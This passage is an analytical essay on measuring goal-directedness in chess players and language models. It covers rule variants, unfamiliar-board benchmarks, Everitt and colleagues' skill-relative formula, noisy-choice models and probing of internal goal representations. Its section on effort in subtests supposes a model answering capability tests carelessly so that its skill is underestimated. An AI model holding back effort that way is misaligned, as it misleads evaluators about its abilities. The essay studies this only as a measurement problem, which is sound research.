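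If the player takes the pawn with its knight, it was able to see what an explosion would do, and the bishop had kept it from making that capture. A player that only repeated familiar moves would have little reason to choose a move that is a blunder in ordinary chess. The choice of position matters because, if the winning move were also natural under ordinary rules, a player running on habit might make it just because its favourite move was no longer available. A single success could be luck, so the tester would need many such pairs of positions. The tester would also need to check that the player leaves the pawn alone under ordinary rules.

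If good play does not return, the tester has learned much less. The player may lack the skill or have no interest in winning. Its habit may also persist after the old move is gone, as it did for the 64% of Luchins' participants who could not solve the last puzzle even though their old method had stopped working. Nobody would say that they did not want to solve it. A baseline also helps, such as the weaker players in Bilalić and colleagues' study, whose results showed how hard the remaining solution was to find without a distraction.

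### When the changed game is a new game

Bilalić and colleagues do not accept the bridge study as evidence that experts are inflexible. They argue that changing the rules of a game creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. They object in the same way to a study in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, because the participants were experts at serving drinks, which is a different skill.

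If that is right, being strong at the standard game does not show that a player has the ability the variant requires. A strong player of standard chess who tries atomic chess for the first time is a beginner with some useful background, and beginners make mistakes such as blowing up their own queens. The fair comparison is with other atomic chess beginners who have a similar background.

The objection can be taken too far. The bridge experts still beat the novices at the altered game, so much of what they knew must have carried over. Kilov defines a domain of expertise roughly as the set of situations that can arise under the rules of an activity. He accepts that if the rules change enough, people can stop being experts without any change in their abilities. But he does not think every new rule creates a new domain, since the rules of chess have changed over the centuries. How much of a player's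 skill should survive a rule change will differ between variants and has to be measured.

### An engine and language models on unfamiliar boards

Pleiss and colleagues tested a chess engine on the same unfamiliar positions as the language models. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- **Familiar** positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players, and nearly all come from well-studied openings.
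- **Near-familiar** positions come from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal start. They do not appear in the database, but they still look something like the early part of a game.
- **Random** positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on randomly chosen squares. Many could never come up in a real game.

The engine was Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations, and its training rewarded it for winning. Pleiss and colleagues gave it two seconds per position.

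Leela's average centipawn loss ranged from 3.91 in one set to 53.72 in another. Pleiss and colleagues do not say which sets these figures belong to, but the lower one is almost certainly for the familiar positions. Its standard deviation is only 5.1, compared with 179.6 for the higher one. Even random legal moves lose only about 100 centipawns on average in the familiar positions, so a strong engine could hardly produce a spread of 180 there. The overall average of 25.10 implies an average of about 18 for the remaining set. The table below assigns the figures this way. The figures for OpenAI's models come from a second analysis that used a different notation to read their moves.

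| Player | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random | Random ÷ familiar | Random − familiar | Illegal moves, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 4 | 18 | 54 | 14 | 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 | 31 | 278 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 207 | 729 | 52 | 715 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35 | 434 | 830 | 24 | 795 | 72% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 | 15 | 782 | 65% |
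| GPT-4o | 175 | 514 | 849 | 5 | 675 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 648 | 893 | 989 | 1.5 | 341 | 96% |

Claude and Gemini ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Claude's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% in random ones, and Gemini's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Stronger models have come out since.

Leela's loss was about 14 times as high on the random boards as on the familiar ones, even though its program and its aim of winning were the same on both. So an engine that searches for the win also plays worse when the board is unfamiliar, at least by this measure.

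The measure probably exaggerates the drop. Random boards are often lopsided, and a player who is a queen ahead can swap a quick win for a slower one, lose several hundred centipawns by the engine's count, and still win. Leela gains nothing from winning by more, so some of its 54 centipawns may have no effect on whether it wins. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that centipawn loss depends on how uneven the position already is, though they expect this to average out over 500 positions. The same caution applies to the language models' figures.

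### Ratios and differences

Pleiss and colleagues measure the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions as a ratio, and they treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of strong generalisation. GPT-3.5 had the best ratio, 1.5, because it played very badly everywhere. The scoring caps the loss at 1,000, so a model that already loses 648 in the openings cannot have a ratio above 1.54. Pleiss and colleagues say the ratio is meaningful only for a player that beats random play in familiar positions, and GPT-3.5 did not.

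A very small loss in familiar positions inflates the ratio. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning has a ratio of 31 in the table but only about 25 in the main analysis, where it lost 12 centipawns in familiar positions and 299 in random ones. Most of the change comes from the familiar positions, where it lost 9 centipawns in the table and 12 in the main analysis, a difference too small to matter in a game. Reasoning improved GPT-5's play in all three sets but doubled its ratio, because it cut the loss in familiar positions by a larger proportion. The absolute gap shrank from 782 centipawns to 278, though Pleiss and colleagues take the higher ratio as a sign that reasoning widens the gap in generalisation.

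Differences in loss can also mislead, because a player has more to lose in some positions than in others. Few moves in a quiet opening are disastrous, whereas on a random board many pieces may be hanging at once. To allow for this, Pleiss and colleagues also divided each model's loss on its legal moves by the loss of a program that picks legal moves at random. In familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did about four times better than the random program. Without extended reasoning, none of the three OpenAI models did better than that program in random positions.

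Leela's ratio of 14 is compatible with pursuing the win, so a ratio of 15 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning cannot show that the model lacks a goal. But Leela's example does not explain how much worse the model played. Leela lost 50 extra centipawns and still played well on the random boards, while the model lost 782 extra centipawns and played no better than chance.

A better comparison is between GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. At minimal effort, 65% of its moves on random boards were illegal, and the average loss on its legal moves was 537. With moderate reasoning, those figures fell to 12% and 186. If the weaker play showed that the model had no goal, we would have to say that it acquired one when someone changed a setting. It makes more sense to say that the model could do more when it had room to work out the position. A person who has to move instantly on a strange board also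 plays badly.

The study cannot isolate unfamiliarity as the cause either. The random boards also had less material (about 24 to 25 points a side, compared with 39 in the openings), odd pawn structures and more tactical danger. Pleiss and colleagues argue that no one can build chess positions that are unfamiliar but otherwise like familiar ones, and they claim only an association. Saariluoma, and Bilalić and colleagues, could get closer to a cause by moving one piece, because they were studying a familiar solution rather than familiarity as a whole.

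### Whether illegal moves are different

Pleiss and colleagues concede that anyone might choose weaker moves on a strange board, and that they have no human results for their positions. But they argue that an unfamiliar board should slow down a player who knows the rules without leading to more illegal moves. The rules for legal moves are the same in every position, and checking them takes no strategic judgement. They cite an experiment in which novice and expert chess players had to detect a double check, with the pieces shown either as the usual symbols or as unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed people down, but error rates stayed below 1%. Leela made no illegal moves in any of the 1,500 positions.

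Leela's perfect record of legal moves is less informative than it looks, because the engine chooses from a list of legal moves and could not have played an illegal one. The program that moves at random also has a perfect record, though it has no goal. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* likewise found that a model trained only to imitate chess moves kept making legal ones in configurations it had never seen. A child may illegally move a pinned piece despite badly wanting to win.

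Nearly all of the illegal moves that GPT-5 made with moderate reasoning in the random positions came from failing to notice a check or to answer it properly. When Pleiss and colleagues scattered the pieces, they ensured only that the side waiting its turn was not in check. As a result, the side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check has to deal with it, which makes most otherwise normal moves illegal. GPT-5 broke the rules in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of those where it was not, or about 59 illegal moves in the 270 positions with a check and 2 in the other 230.

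For the models that reasoned less, checks explain only some of the illegal moves. When GPT-4o was not in check, it made illegal moves in 32.7% of near-familiar positions and 51.7% of random ones. So Pleiss and colleagues have good evidence that these models do not apply the rules reliably on strange boards. Their comparison with humans is weaker, since spotting a double check is much simpler than producing a legal move on a board of scattered pieces. The models also had to work out where the pieces stood from a line of text. Kilov describes a study in which experts at blindfold chess lost track of the pieces once the moves were random. A blindfold master in that situation would soon propose an illegal move, but would still want to win just as much.

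The prompt had warned the models that an illegal move would count as a failed attempt, so a model trying to do well had good reason to avoid one. The many illegal moves suggest that the models could not keep track of the board, which is a failure of capability. Pleiss and colleagues interpret these moves as a failure to apply the rules robustly and make no claim about what the models were trying to do.

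### Thinking longer about strange boards

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used an average of 3,426 reasoning tokens on a familiar position, 11,800 on a near-familiar one and 16,953 on a random one. (Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model produces one at a time.) It used about five times as many tokens on random positions as on familiar ones without being told to. A player that only matched each position to a remembered move would have no obvious use for the extra tokens, so the counts are some evidence that the model was doing more than recall.

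Pleiss and colleagues see evidence of an inefficient search. They calculate that 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.6% in familiar positions, 7.2% in near-familiar ones and 3.8% in random ones, and infer that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. But these figures are the total improvement divided by the number of tokens, so they are lower when the model thinks longer, even if the first few thousand tokens helped just as much on every kind of board. The total improvement was 77% in familiar positions, 85% in near-familiar ones and 65% in random ones, so reasoning helped most, proportionally, in near-familiar positions, which were absent from the database.

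The token counts alone do not show what the effort was for. A model may write more because it is comparing moves by their chances of winning, because it keeps losing track of the knight, or because it was trained to continue until it is confident in an answer. Bilalić and colleagues could tell what the masters were doing with their extra seconds because they had asked the masters to think aloud, and the recordings showed them searching for a shorter win. To interpret GPT-5's extra tokens in the same way, someone would have to read its reasoning and check whether the model rejects moves because of how they would affect the result.

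## Measuring goal pursuit relative to available skill

How well a player does in a rule variant depends on how much skill it has there and on how much of that skill it uses. Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two in language models. They define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". To measure it, they compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by using all of its relevant skill:

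goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-skill return − random return)

The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower or the points scored in a match. The random return is the average for a player that picks its actions at random. The full-skill return is the best average that a player with the tested player's skills could achieve. A player that does as well as its skills allow gets 1, and one that does only as well as chance gets 0. A negative value means the player does worse than chance, and a value above 1 means the tester has underestimated its skills.

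The formula is undefined when skill makes no difference to the return. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. Its full-skill return equals its random return, so the formula divides zero by zero. That seems right, because we can't infer from the stone's failure to reach the cheese whether it wants any.

### The block-stacking tasks

Everitt and colleagues tested models on four tasks in a simulated world of toy blocks. The models output commands such as "measure a" or "stack a on b", and the program returned the result of each command.

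| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
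| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All five |

Each task used three to five blocks, between 5 and 10 cm high. The measurements were noisy, and about a third of those for an 8 cm block would be off by more than 0.8 cm. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error. The model was told in the prompt that repeated measurements would help, and was given no limit on them. In Plan and Execute, a random action had a 20% chance of replacing the one the model had chosen, and a passage from Wikipedia had a 20% chance of appearing in the program's report as a distraction.

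The full-skill return comes from a simulation. For the two-block tower, the researchers first had the model estimate the height of a single block as a task on its own and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 rounds of the tower task with a player that makes the same errors but always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.5 cm high. The simulation draws three errors from the model's record, say −0.2, −0.6 and +0.3, so the imaginary player estimates the heights as 8.8, 7.4 and 7.8 cm. It stacks the first and third blocks and gets 16.5 cm, while the best possible tower is 17.0 cm. Picking two blocks at random would give 16.3 cm on average. If the imaginary player averages 16.9 cm over many rounds and the real model averages 16.6 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16.6 − 16.3) / (16.9 − 16.3) = 0.5. The model's towers are about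 98% as tall as the best ones, but stacking any two blocks gives most of that height, so the formula subtracts the random return.

In the two-tower tasks, the imaginary player considers as many arrangements as the model listed, misjudges their heights the way the model did, and makes the same kinds of mistakes in choosing and building one.

### Results for models from early 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, especially on the tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then continued without taking them and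 built a tower that was not the best one available.

No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high goal-directedness on it. They built towers about as well during the larger task as when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did no better than the others on the whole task, even though they were nearly perfect builders in the separate test, so their goal-directedness was lower, which a tester could not have seen from the towers alone.

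The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and that order mostly held in a separate test with a tower that keeps falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but even with encouragement its return stayed well below what it would have achieved using its full skill.

The researchers tested whether conversation length explained the lower scores on the larger tasks, since long conversations can make language models less accurate. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

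### Related measures on newer models

These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the program's replies. Later studies have used similar scales but do not adjust the top of the scale to each model's own skill.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. On its scale, 0 is the cost of a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level each week, regardless of any warning signs. The top of the scale, 1, is the average cost of a program that receives the same weekly reports as the model and calculates how likely each hidden problem is. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. All four detected 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, and the two with negative scores were slightly quicker than the others.

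Deciding how much to order is a skill, just as noticing problems is. In one run, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure but ordered 80 units when customers were buying about 20 a week and another 117 were already on their way. That looks more like overreaction than indifference. A tester who treated noticing problems as the only relevant skill would overestimate the full-skill return, underestimate goal-directedness, and conclude that Grok and DeepSeek had hardly tried.

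Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied repeated games with two possible moves against an opponent with fixed habits. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, covered 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. But the researchers could read an estimate of the opponent's habits from the model's internal activity. A player that responded perfectly to that estimate would have covered about 97.5%. With this as the full-skill return, the model's goal-directedness would be 0.344 / 0.975, or about 0.35. This figure is probably too low, because finding the best response requires combining the estimate with a table of payoffs, and the prompt allowed only a one-letter answer.

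*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested a simpler skill. Google's Gemma 2 27B calculated a value for each option using a standard formula and then had to act on the results. According to Deb and Krishnan's summary, the reasoning was correct for 87% of decisions, but models still chose the option that looked best from past rewards over the one they had just calculated to be optimal. Picking the largest of several numbers takes very little skill, so lack of skill is a much weaker explanation for these choices.

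### A worked chess example

Suppose a language model plays ordinary and atomic chess against the same opponent, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. In this invented example, random moves average 0.02 points per game in either form. The model averages 0.80 in ordinary chess and 0.20 in atomic chess, where tests of its separate skills predict that it could average at most 0.25.

Judged against its standard game, the model reaches

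(0.20 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.18 / 0.78 ≈ 0.23.

Judged against its skill in the variant, it reaches

(0.20 − 0.02) / (0.25 − 0.02) = 0.18 / 0.23 ≈ 0.78.

The lower figure assumes that all of the model's skill at ordinary chess carries over to the changed rules, which is the only reason the model seems to have almost stopped trying. The higher figure is a minimum, since 0.25 is the most the model could score. If the model's real limit were 0.22, the higher figure would rise to 0.90.

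When the full-skill return is this close to the random return, small errors change the goal-directedness estimate a lot. Over 100 games, a score of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.08, which puts the model's goal-directedness anywhere from 0.43 to 1.13. With 1,000 games, the range narrows to between 0.67 and 0.89, before allowing for any error in the predicted 0.25.

To predict that 0.25, the tester would have to check at least three skills. The first is knowing which moves are legal. *ChessArena* (2025) tests this in ordinary chess by asking a model to name the piece on a given square and list all its legal moves, including cases where it has none. A version for atomic chess would need to include captures that are illegal because they blow up the player's own king. The second skill is seeing the immediate consequences of the new rule, such as which pieces a capture removes. The third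 is recognising a won position, which the tester can check by asking the player whether a game is over or which side is better. Some questions from *ChessQA*, which range from basic rules to judging positions, could be adapted for this.

Averaging the results of these tests would not predict a score, because mistakes build up over a game. A simulation like the one for the blocks would work better. In each position, an imaginary player would:

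1. List the legal moves, missing some and adding illegal ones as often as the real player did.
2. Work out the position after each move, with the real player's mistakes about explosions.
3. Take an atomic chess engine's rating of each position and add an error drawn from the real player's misjudgements.
4. Play the highest-rated move, wait for the opponent's reply and start again.

The full-skill return is the average score over several thousand such games. The random return is the average score when the same program picks legal moves at random. *ChessArena* does something similar for single positions, comparing the winning chances after a model's move with the average over all legal moves.

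This procedure can predict poor play from a player that did very well in the subtests. Suppose a player wrongly sees a win in only 3% of the moves it considers. If 30 moves are available and the errors are independent, the chance that it sees at least one false win is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%. The player picks whichever move looks best, so it will often pick a move that it wrongly thinks wins.

A careful player would look again at a move that seems to win. If the subtests show that the real player catches half of its errors on a second look, the imaginary player should get a second look too. It should also consider the opponent's replies if the real player can. Otherwise the predicted limit will be too low, and the real player's goal-directedness may come out above 1.

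### Effort in the subtests

A player that makes little effort in the match may also make little effort in the subtests. Suppose the chess model could have scored 0.60 in atomic chess, but answered the subtests so carelessly that it seemed capable of only 0.25. Its measured goal-directedness would be 0.78, but its true goal-directedness would be 0.18 / 0.58, or 0.31.

Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. If that were wrong, they argue, the models would either have scored 1 throughout or done worse only because the conversations were long. Their argument is good evidence that the models used less of their skill in the larger tasks, but not that they used all of it in the subtasks. The researchers also treat the number of measurements in the height-estimation subtask as a second sign of goal-directedness, and models that scored lower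 on the main tasks mostly took fewer measurements there. If those models were also holding back in the subtask, they had more skill than the simulation gave them, and their true goal-directedness was lower than reported.

A tester can repeat the subtests with different encouragement. If encouragement raises a result, the earlier result was too low, but if it has no effect, the model may still not be doing its best. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short messages to a wide range of tasks for five models. Saying that the task was meaningless or that effort would make no difference reliably lowered the quality of the answers, while promises of money, threats and encouragement had mixed effects.

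### Seeing how the skills fit together

A player might answer every question about explosions correctly but fail to consider explosions when choosing its own moves. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for this problem and found that the models nearly always had the right plan. On three of the four tasks, though, the prompt had to include a hint that a model's first arrangement might not be the best.

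Combining skills can be much harder than using them one at a time. Sobotka and colleagues trained programs to identify, from a model's internal activity, which of two types of opponent the model was facing. For the larger models, these programs were right more than 75% of the time when one step of inference was enough, but less than 65% when it took two. The longer problems also differed in other ways, so the extra step may not explain the whole drop. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures by AI agents, leaves open whether such failures are built into language models or result from how developers train them, and notes that the design of the tests may account for some of them.

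The tester could lead the chess player through each move, asking it to list the legal moves, say what each would destroy, rate the results and then choose. If its score rises from 0.20 to 0.25, its skills still work when it uses them together. But the tester has also supplied the plan, which would help a player that did not know how to choose a move and might also help one that knew how but had not bothered.

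### Other goals and old habits

The formula measures pursuit of only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught their models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing something else, such as the old objective in a game like Horde. A tester who suspects this can recalculate the score from the same moves with a different return.

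A high score also does not show why the player chose its moves. If habits from ordinary chess happen to score 0.20 in atomic chess, a player that relies entirely on recall will also reach 0.78. Deb and Krishnan's fixed ordering rule suggests replacing the random player, as the baseline, with one that follows the old habits. Suppose a program that plays good ordinary chess and ignores explosions scores 0.15 in atomic chess. With that baseline, the model reaches (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.50, so it has gained half of what its skill could add to habit alone. This is better evidence of goal pursuit than the 0.78, provided that the program is a fair stand-in for the model's habits.

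### Holding difficulty constant in mazes

Estimating the return a player would get by using all its available skill takes a lot of work. Rotating and mirroring the grids, as Arghal and colleagues did, partly avoids this work, because a model should have about the same skill in a maze as in the maze's mirror image.

The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from no walls to dense mazes. GPT-OSS-20B made the best available move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% of the time in the largest. It never chose a wrong move in grids without walls, but a third of its moves were wrong in the densest mazes. The researchers set its reasoning effort to low because otherwise it did not finish reasoning about the hardest grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

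The lack of a significant difference across 300 pairs of original and altered grids fits a model that was heading for the goal with limited skill, but it does not rule out every habit. If the starting points and goals were scattered evenly, a model that tended to go right would gain in some mirrored grids what it lost in others, so its average would stay the same. A tester would have to compare the individual moves in each pair to detect such a habit.

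### What a represented goal adds

When a model makes a wrong move, its behaviour alone may not show whether it misjudged the situation or was not heading for the goal. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map from GPT-OSS-20B that can help to distinguish the two. They used probes, which are small programs trained to predict what is on each square from the model's activations.

The best probes classified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. They rarely missed the goal, but they often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Their top prediction for the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. They showed the positions of walls much less clearly.

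The researchers then checked the model's moves against this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the decoded map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. The share was lowest in the densest mazes, at 37.4%.

These figures need some caution because some wrong moves would fit the map by chance. There are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good. The map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real maze did (about 82.5% of all moves were right on the map and about 87% in the maze), so it was not a complete record of what the model used. The researchers suggest that choosing one square each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty about where they are.

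The same method could help with atomic chess. Suppose a model takes a bishop and blows up its own queen. If a probe shows that the model expected the queen to survive, the capture was a reasonable move based on a false belief. If it shows that the model expected to lose the queen, the tester needs another explanation, such as habit or a different goal.

### Why representing a goal is not yet pursuing it

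A chess commentator knows where both kings are and what each player is trying to do, but is not trying to win. A language model can also keep track of a goal because the text mentions it, whether or not the goal affects what the model does.

To show that a model uses such information, researchers change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying activations from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying them in one layer (one stage of the model's processing) never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying them in all layers at once always did. But copying every layer at the part of the prompt that describes the maze is close to giving the model a different maze, so this shows little about whether the model used the map they had decoded to choose its moves.

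Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, got further with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes computer code. Each prompt listed several steps for a program, such as checking a list for palindromes. The researchers found a signal for the next step before the model began to write it. When they copied the signal into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there up to 96% of the time. The signal therefore affected which step the model carried out, and the model adapted its code to the new language.

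They also found that the model's next step could be read from its activations for the code it had already written, but these activations had little influence on which step it took. When they replaced them with activations from a program with a different next step, the model switched to that step only 6% of the time. When they instead replaced the activations for the list of steps in the prompt, it switched 89% of the time. The model was mostly relying on its instructions. A tester who had read only the activations for the code would have correctly identified the next step, but not what was guiding the model.

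For a chess-playing model, the equivalent experiment would be to find where the model represents the winning condition, change it from exploding the king to losing every piece, and see whether the model starts giving its pieces away. Passing this test would not show how persistently the model pursues the goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of the size they studied do not reliably keep pursuing a goal when they meet an unexpected obstacle.

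## Consistent move preferences

Estimating what a player could achieve with all its skill takes many tests, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the estimate. It is easier to look at which moves the player tends to choose. A *move preference* is a stable tendency to choose moves that serve one outcome over moves that do not. A player can clearly prefer to win and still lose almost every game, because it only has to choose moves that help it win more often than chance would predict, and a single blunder can lose a game.

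### Choosing with noise

A simple way to describe such a player is the noisy-choice model. The player gives each available move a value and tends to pick moves with higher values, but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability that it picks move m is

P(m) = exp(β × v(m)) / Σ exp(β × v(m′)),

where v(m) is the value of the move and the sum runs over every available move m′. The values depend on the outcome the tester is asking about. To test for a preference for winning, the tester gives higher values to moves that improve the player's chances of winning.

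The number β (beta) measures how strongly the choices depend on the values. Suppose a player has three moves worth 1, 0 and 0. With a β of 1, the player picks the best move with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 1), or 0.58, and each of the other two with probability 0.21. A player that chose at random would pick the best move with probability 0.33.

| β | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 |
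| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

A player with a β of 1 makes a mistake in about four positions out of ten. If a game contained 30 such positions and one mistake were enough to lose, the player would survive about one game in 15 million. A tester who looked only at results could not tell this player from one that moved at random.

The choices themselves can. Suppose the player picks the best move in 50 of 100 positions. Each time it does so, the evidence for the preference over random choice is multiplied by 0.58 / 0.33, or more exactly 1.728. Each time it picks another move, the evidence is multiplied by 0.636. Altogether,

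1.728^50 × 0.636^50 ≈ 112,

so the result favours the preference by roughly 110 to 1, even though the player was wrong half the time. The evidence would be about even if it had found 45 of the best moves, and each further one multiplies the odds by 2.72.

A tester can't infer from a low β alone why a player chooses badly. A beginner who misjudges which move wins a piece and an expert who sees the move but doesn't care enough to play it might both have a β of 1. To tell them apart, the tester still has to measure performance relative to skill. β also depends on the units of value. It is 100 times smaller if the tester counts in hundredths of a pawn instead of whole pawns.

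### Random choice is the wrong rival

People who doubt that a player has a goal usually suspect that it relies on recall, and rarely believe that it moves at random. A player that relies on recall will often find the best move, because its habits come from games in which those moves worked.

Suppose the habit of taking the most valuable undefended piece picks the best move in half of the positions and one of the other two moves in the rest. This habit predicts 50 best moves out of 100, exactly the number observed. The result that favoured the preference over random choice by 110 to 1 favours the habit over the preference by about 3 to 1. If we lower β to 0.69, the preference also predicts 50 out of 100, so the two explanations fit equally well.

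The tester therefore needs positions in which the explanations predict different moves. Imagine a variant in which a player wins by moving their king to one of the four centre squares, and checkmate only draws. A useful position would offer at least these three moves:

- Recapturing a pawn, which players almost always do in similar positions in standard chess. Recall predicts this move.
- An odd-looking retreat that gives checkmate. The old objective predicts it.
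- A king move to the centre, which would be reckless in standard chess. The new objective predicts it.

The tester can use a large database of standard games to check which move a player relying on recall would choose. The three moves should also be about equally easy to find, or the player may choose the recapture just because it didn't notice the others.

Suppose the player faces 20 such positions and makes the king move in ten, the recapture in six and the checkmate in four. If we give each explanation a β of 1, the odds between two of them are 2.72 raised to the difference between the counts of the moves they predict. These results favour the new objective over recall by 2.72^4, or about 55 to 1, and over the old objective by about 400 to 1. But they favour it over random choice by only 2.6 to 1, so the tester should not rule out random choice yet and should try more positions.

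These odds assume that the positions are independent. If the king always moves from the same square and the player has some quirk about that square, 20 positions may provide little more evidence than one. A preference for an outcome should persist when the pieces, the side and the stage of the game change, because the outcome is all that the winning moves then have in common.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

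MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the noisy-choice model into a general measure. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure takes a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and finds the β with which it best predicts what the system does. It then compares that prediction with one that treats every option as equally likely. For a single decision with n options, the score is

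the average of ln P(chosen option) − ln(1/n), using the best β.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The best-fitting model also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50. For a coin toss, the average is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

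MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. The player that found 50 of 100 best moves scores 0.059 per position, or 5.9 in total, and exp(5.9) gives odds of about 360 to 1. These odds are higher than the earlier 110 to 1 because β is now set to its best-fitting value, 0.69, instead of being fixed at 1.

The score depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues put a simulated agent in a grid with a cliff along one edge and gradually enlarged the target area. The agent played perfectly each time, but its score for the stated goal fell as the area grew, because more ways of moving would have reached it anyway. When they had a program search for the goal that best explained the agent's moves, the score stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and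 so looked as if it wanted those in particular.

They also prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through some state in between, the system looks at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the outcome. Apart from the clock and rules about repeated positions, a chess move affects the result only through the position it leads to. A tester can therefore study which positions a player steers toward without waiting to see who wins. The reverse does not hold, since a player that steers toward positions with more pieces may want to win or may just like having pieces.

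MacDermott and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none. A system that pursues something the tester has not thought of can get a misleadingly low score. The score can also be misleadingly high if the outcomes include the system's own actions, because every fixed pattern of behaviour then perfectly fits the goal of behaving that way. They therefore think measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would not be very informative.

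The measure has the same weakness as the odds of 110 to 1, because it also uses random choice as the alternative explanation. It is more useful for comparing goals. A tester can score the old and new objectives on the same moves, then check whether a database of standard games predicts the player's choices better than either objective does. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from spurious ones, which fit the behaviour only in familiar conditions. A rule variant is one such change.

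### A network that copied an engine

The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues built is a good test of what a preference shows, because we know where its preferences came from. They trained it on ChessBench, a dataset of about 528 million positions from Lichess games, each paired with the move that Stockfish rated highest. The network, which has about 270 million adjustable numbers, learned to predict that move from a description of the board. It never played a game during training and got no reward for winning. When it plays, it does not search through possible continuations.

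To test the network on unfamiliar positions, researchers removed about 2.5 million positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, from its training data. They then tested it on puzzles from Lichess. On ordinary puzzles, where only one move is good, the network chose Stockfish's move 70.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% on puzzles with the unusual sets of pieces. It found the complete solution to 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unusual ones. Its preference for strong moves therefore extended to kinds of positions absent from its training data.

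The network's agreement with Stockfish fell to 22.7% in the starting positions of Chess960, but this is little evidence about its preferences. Many opening moves are about equally good, and 88.8% of the network's choices were among Stockfish's top ten. Counting exact matches treats the second-best move as a failure even if it is only slightly worse, while the noisy-choice model accounts for the value of each move. The network did fail on boards with two to four white rooks, up to 15 white knights and almost nothing else. It agreed with Stockfish on only 2% of moves there, although 90.2% of its moves were legal.

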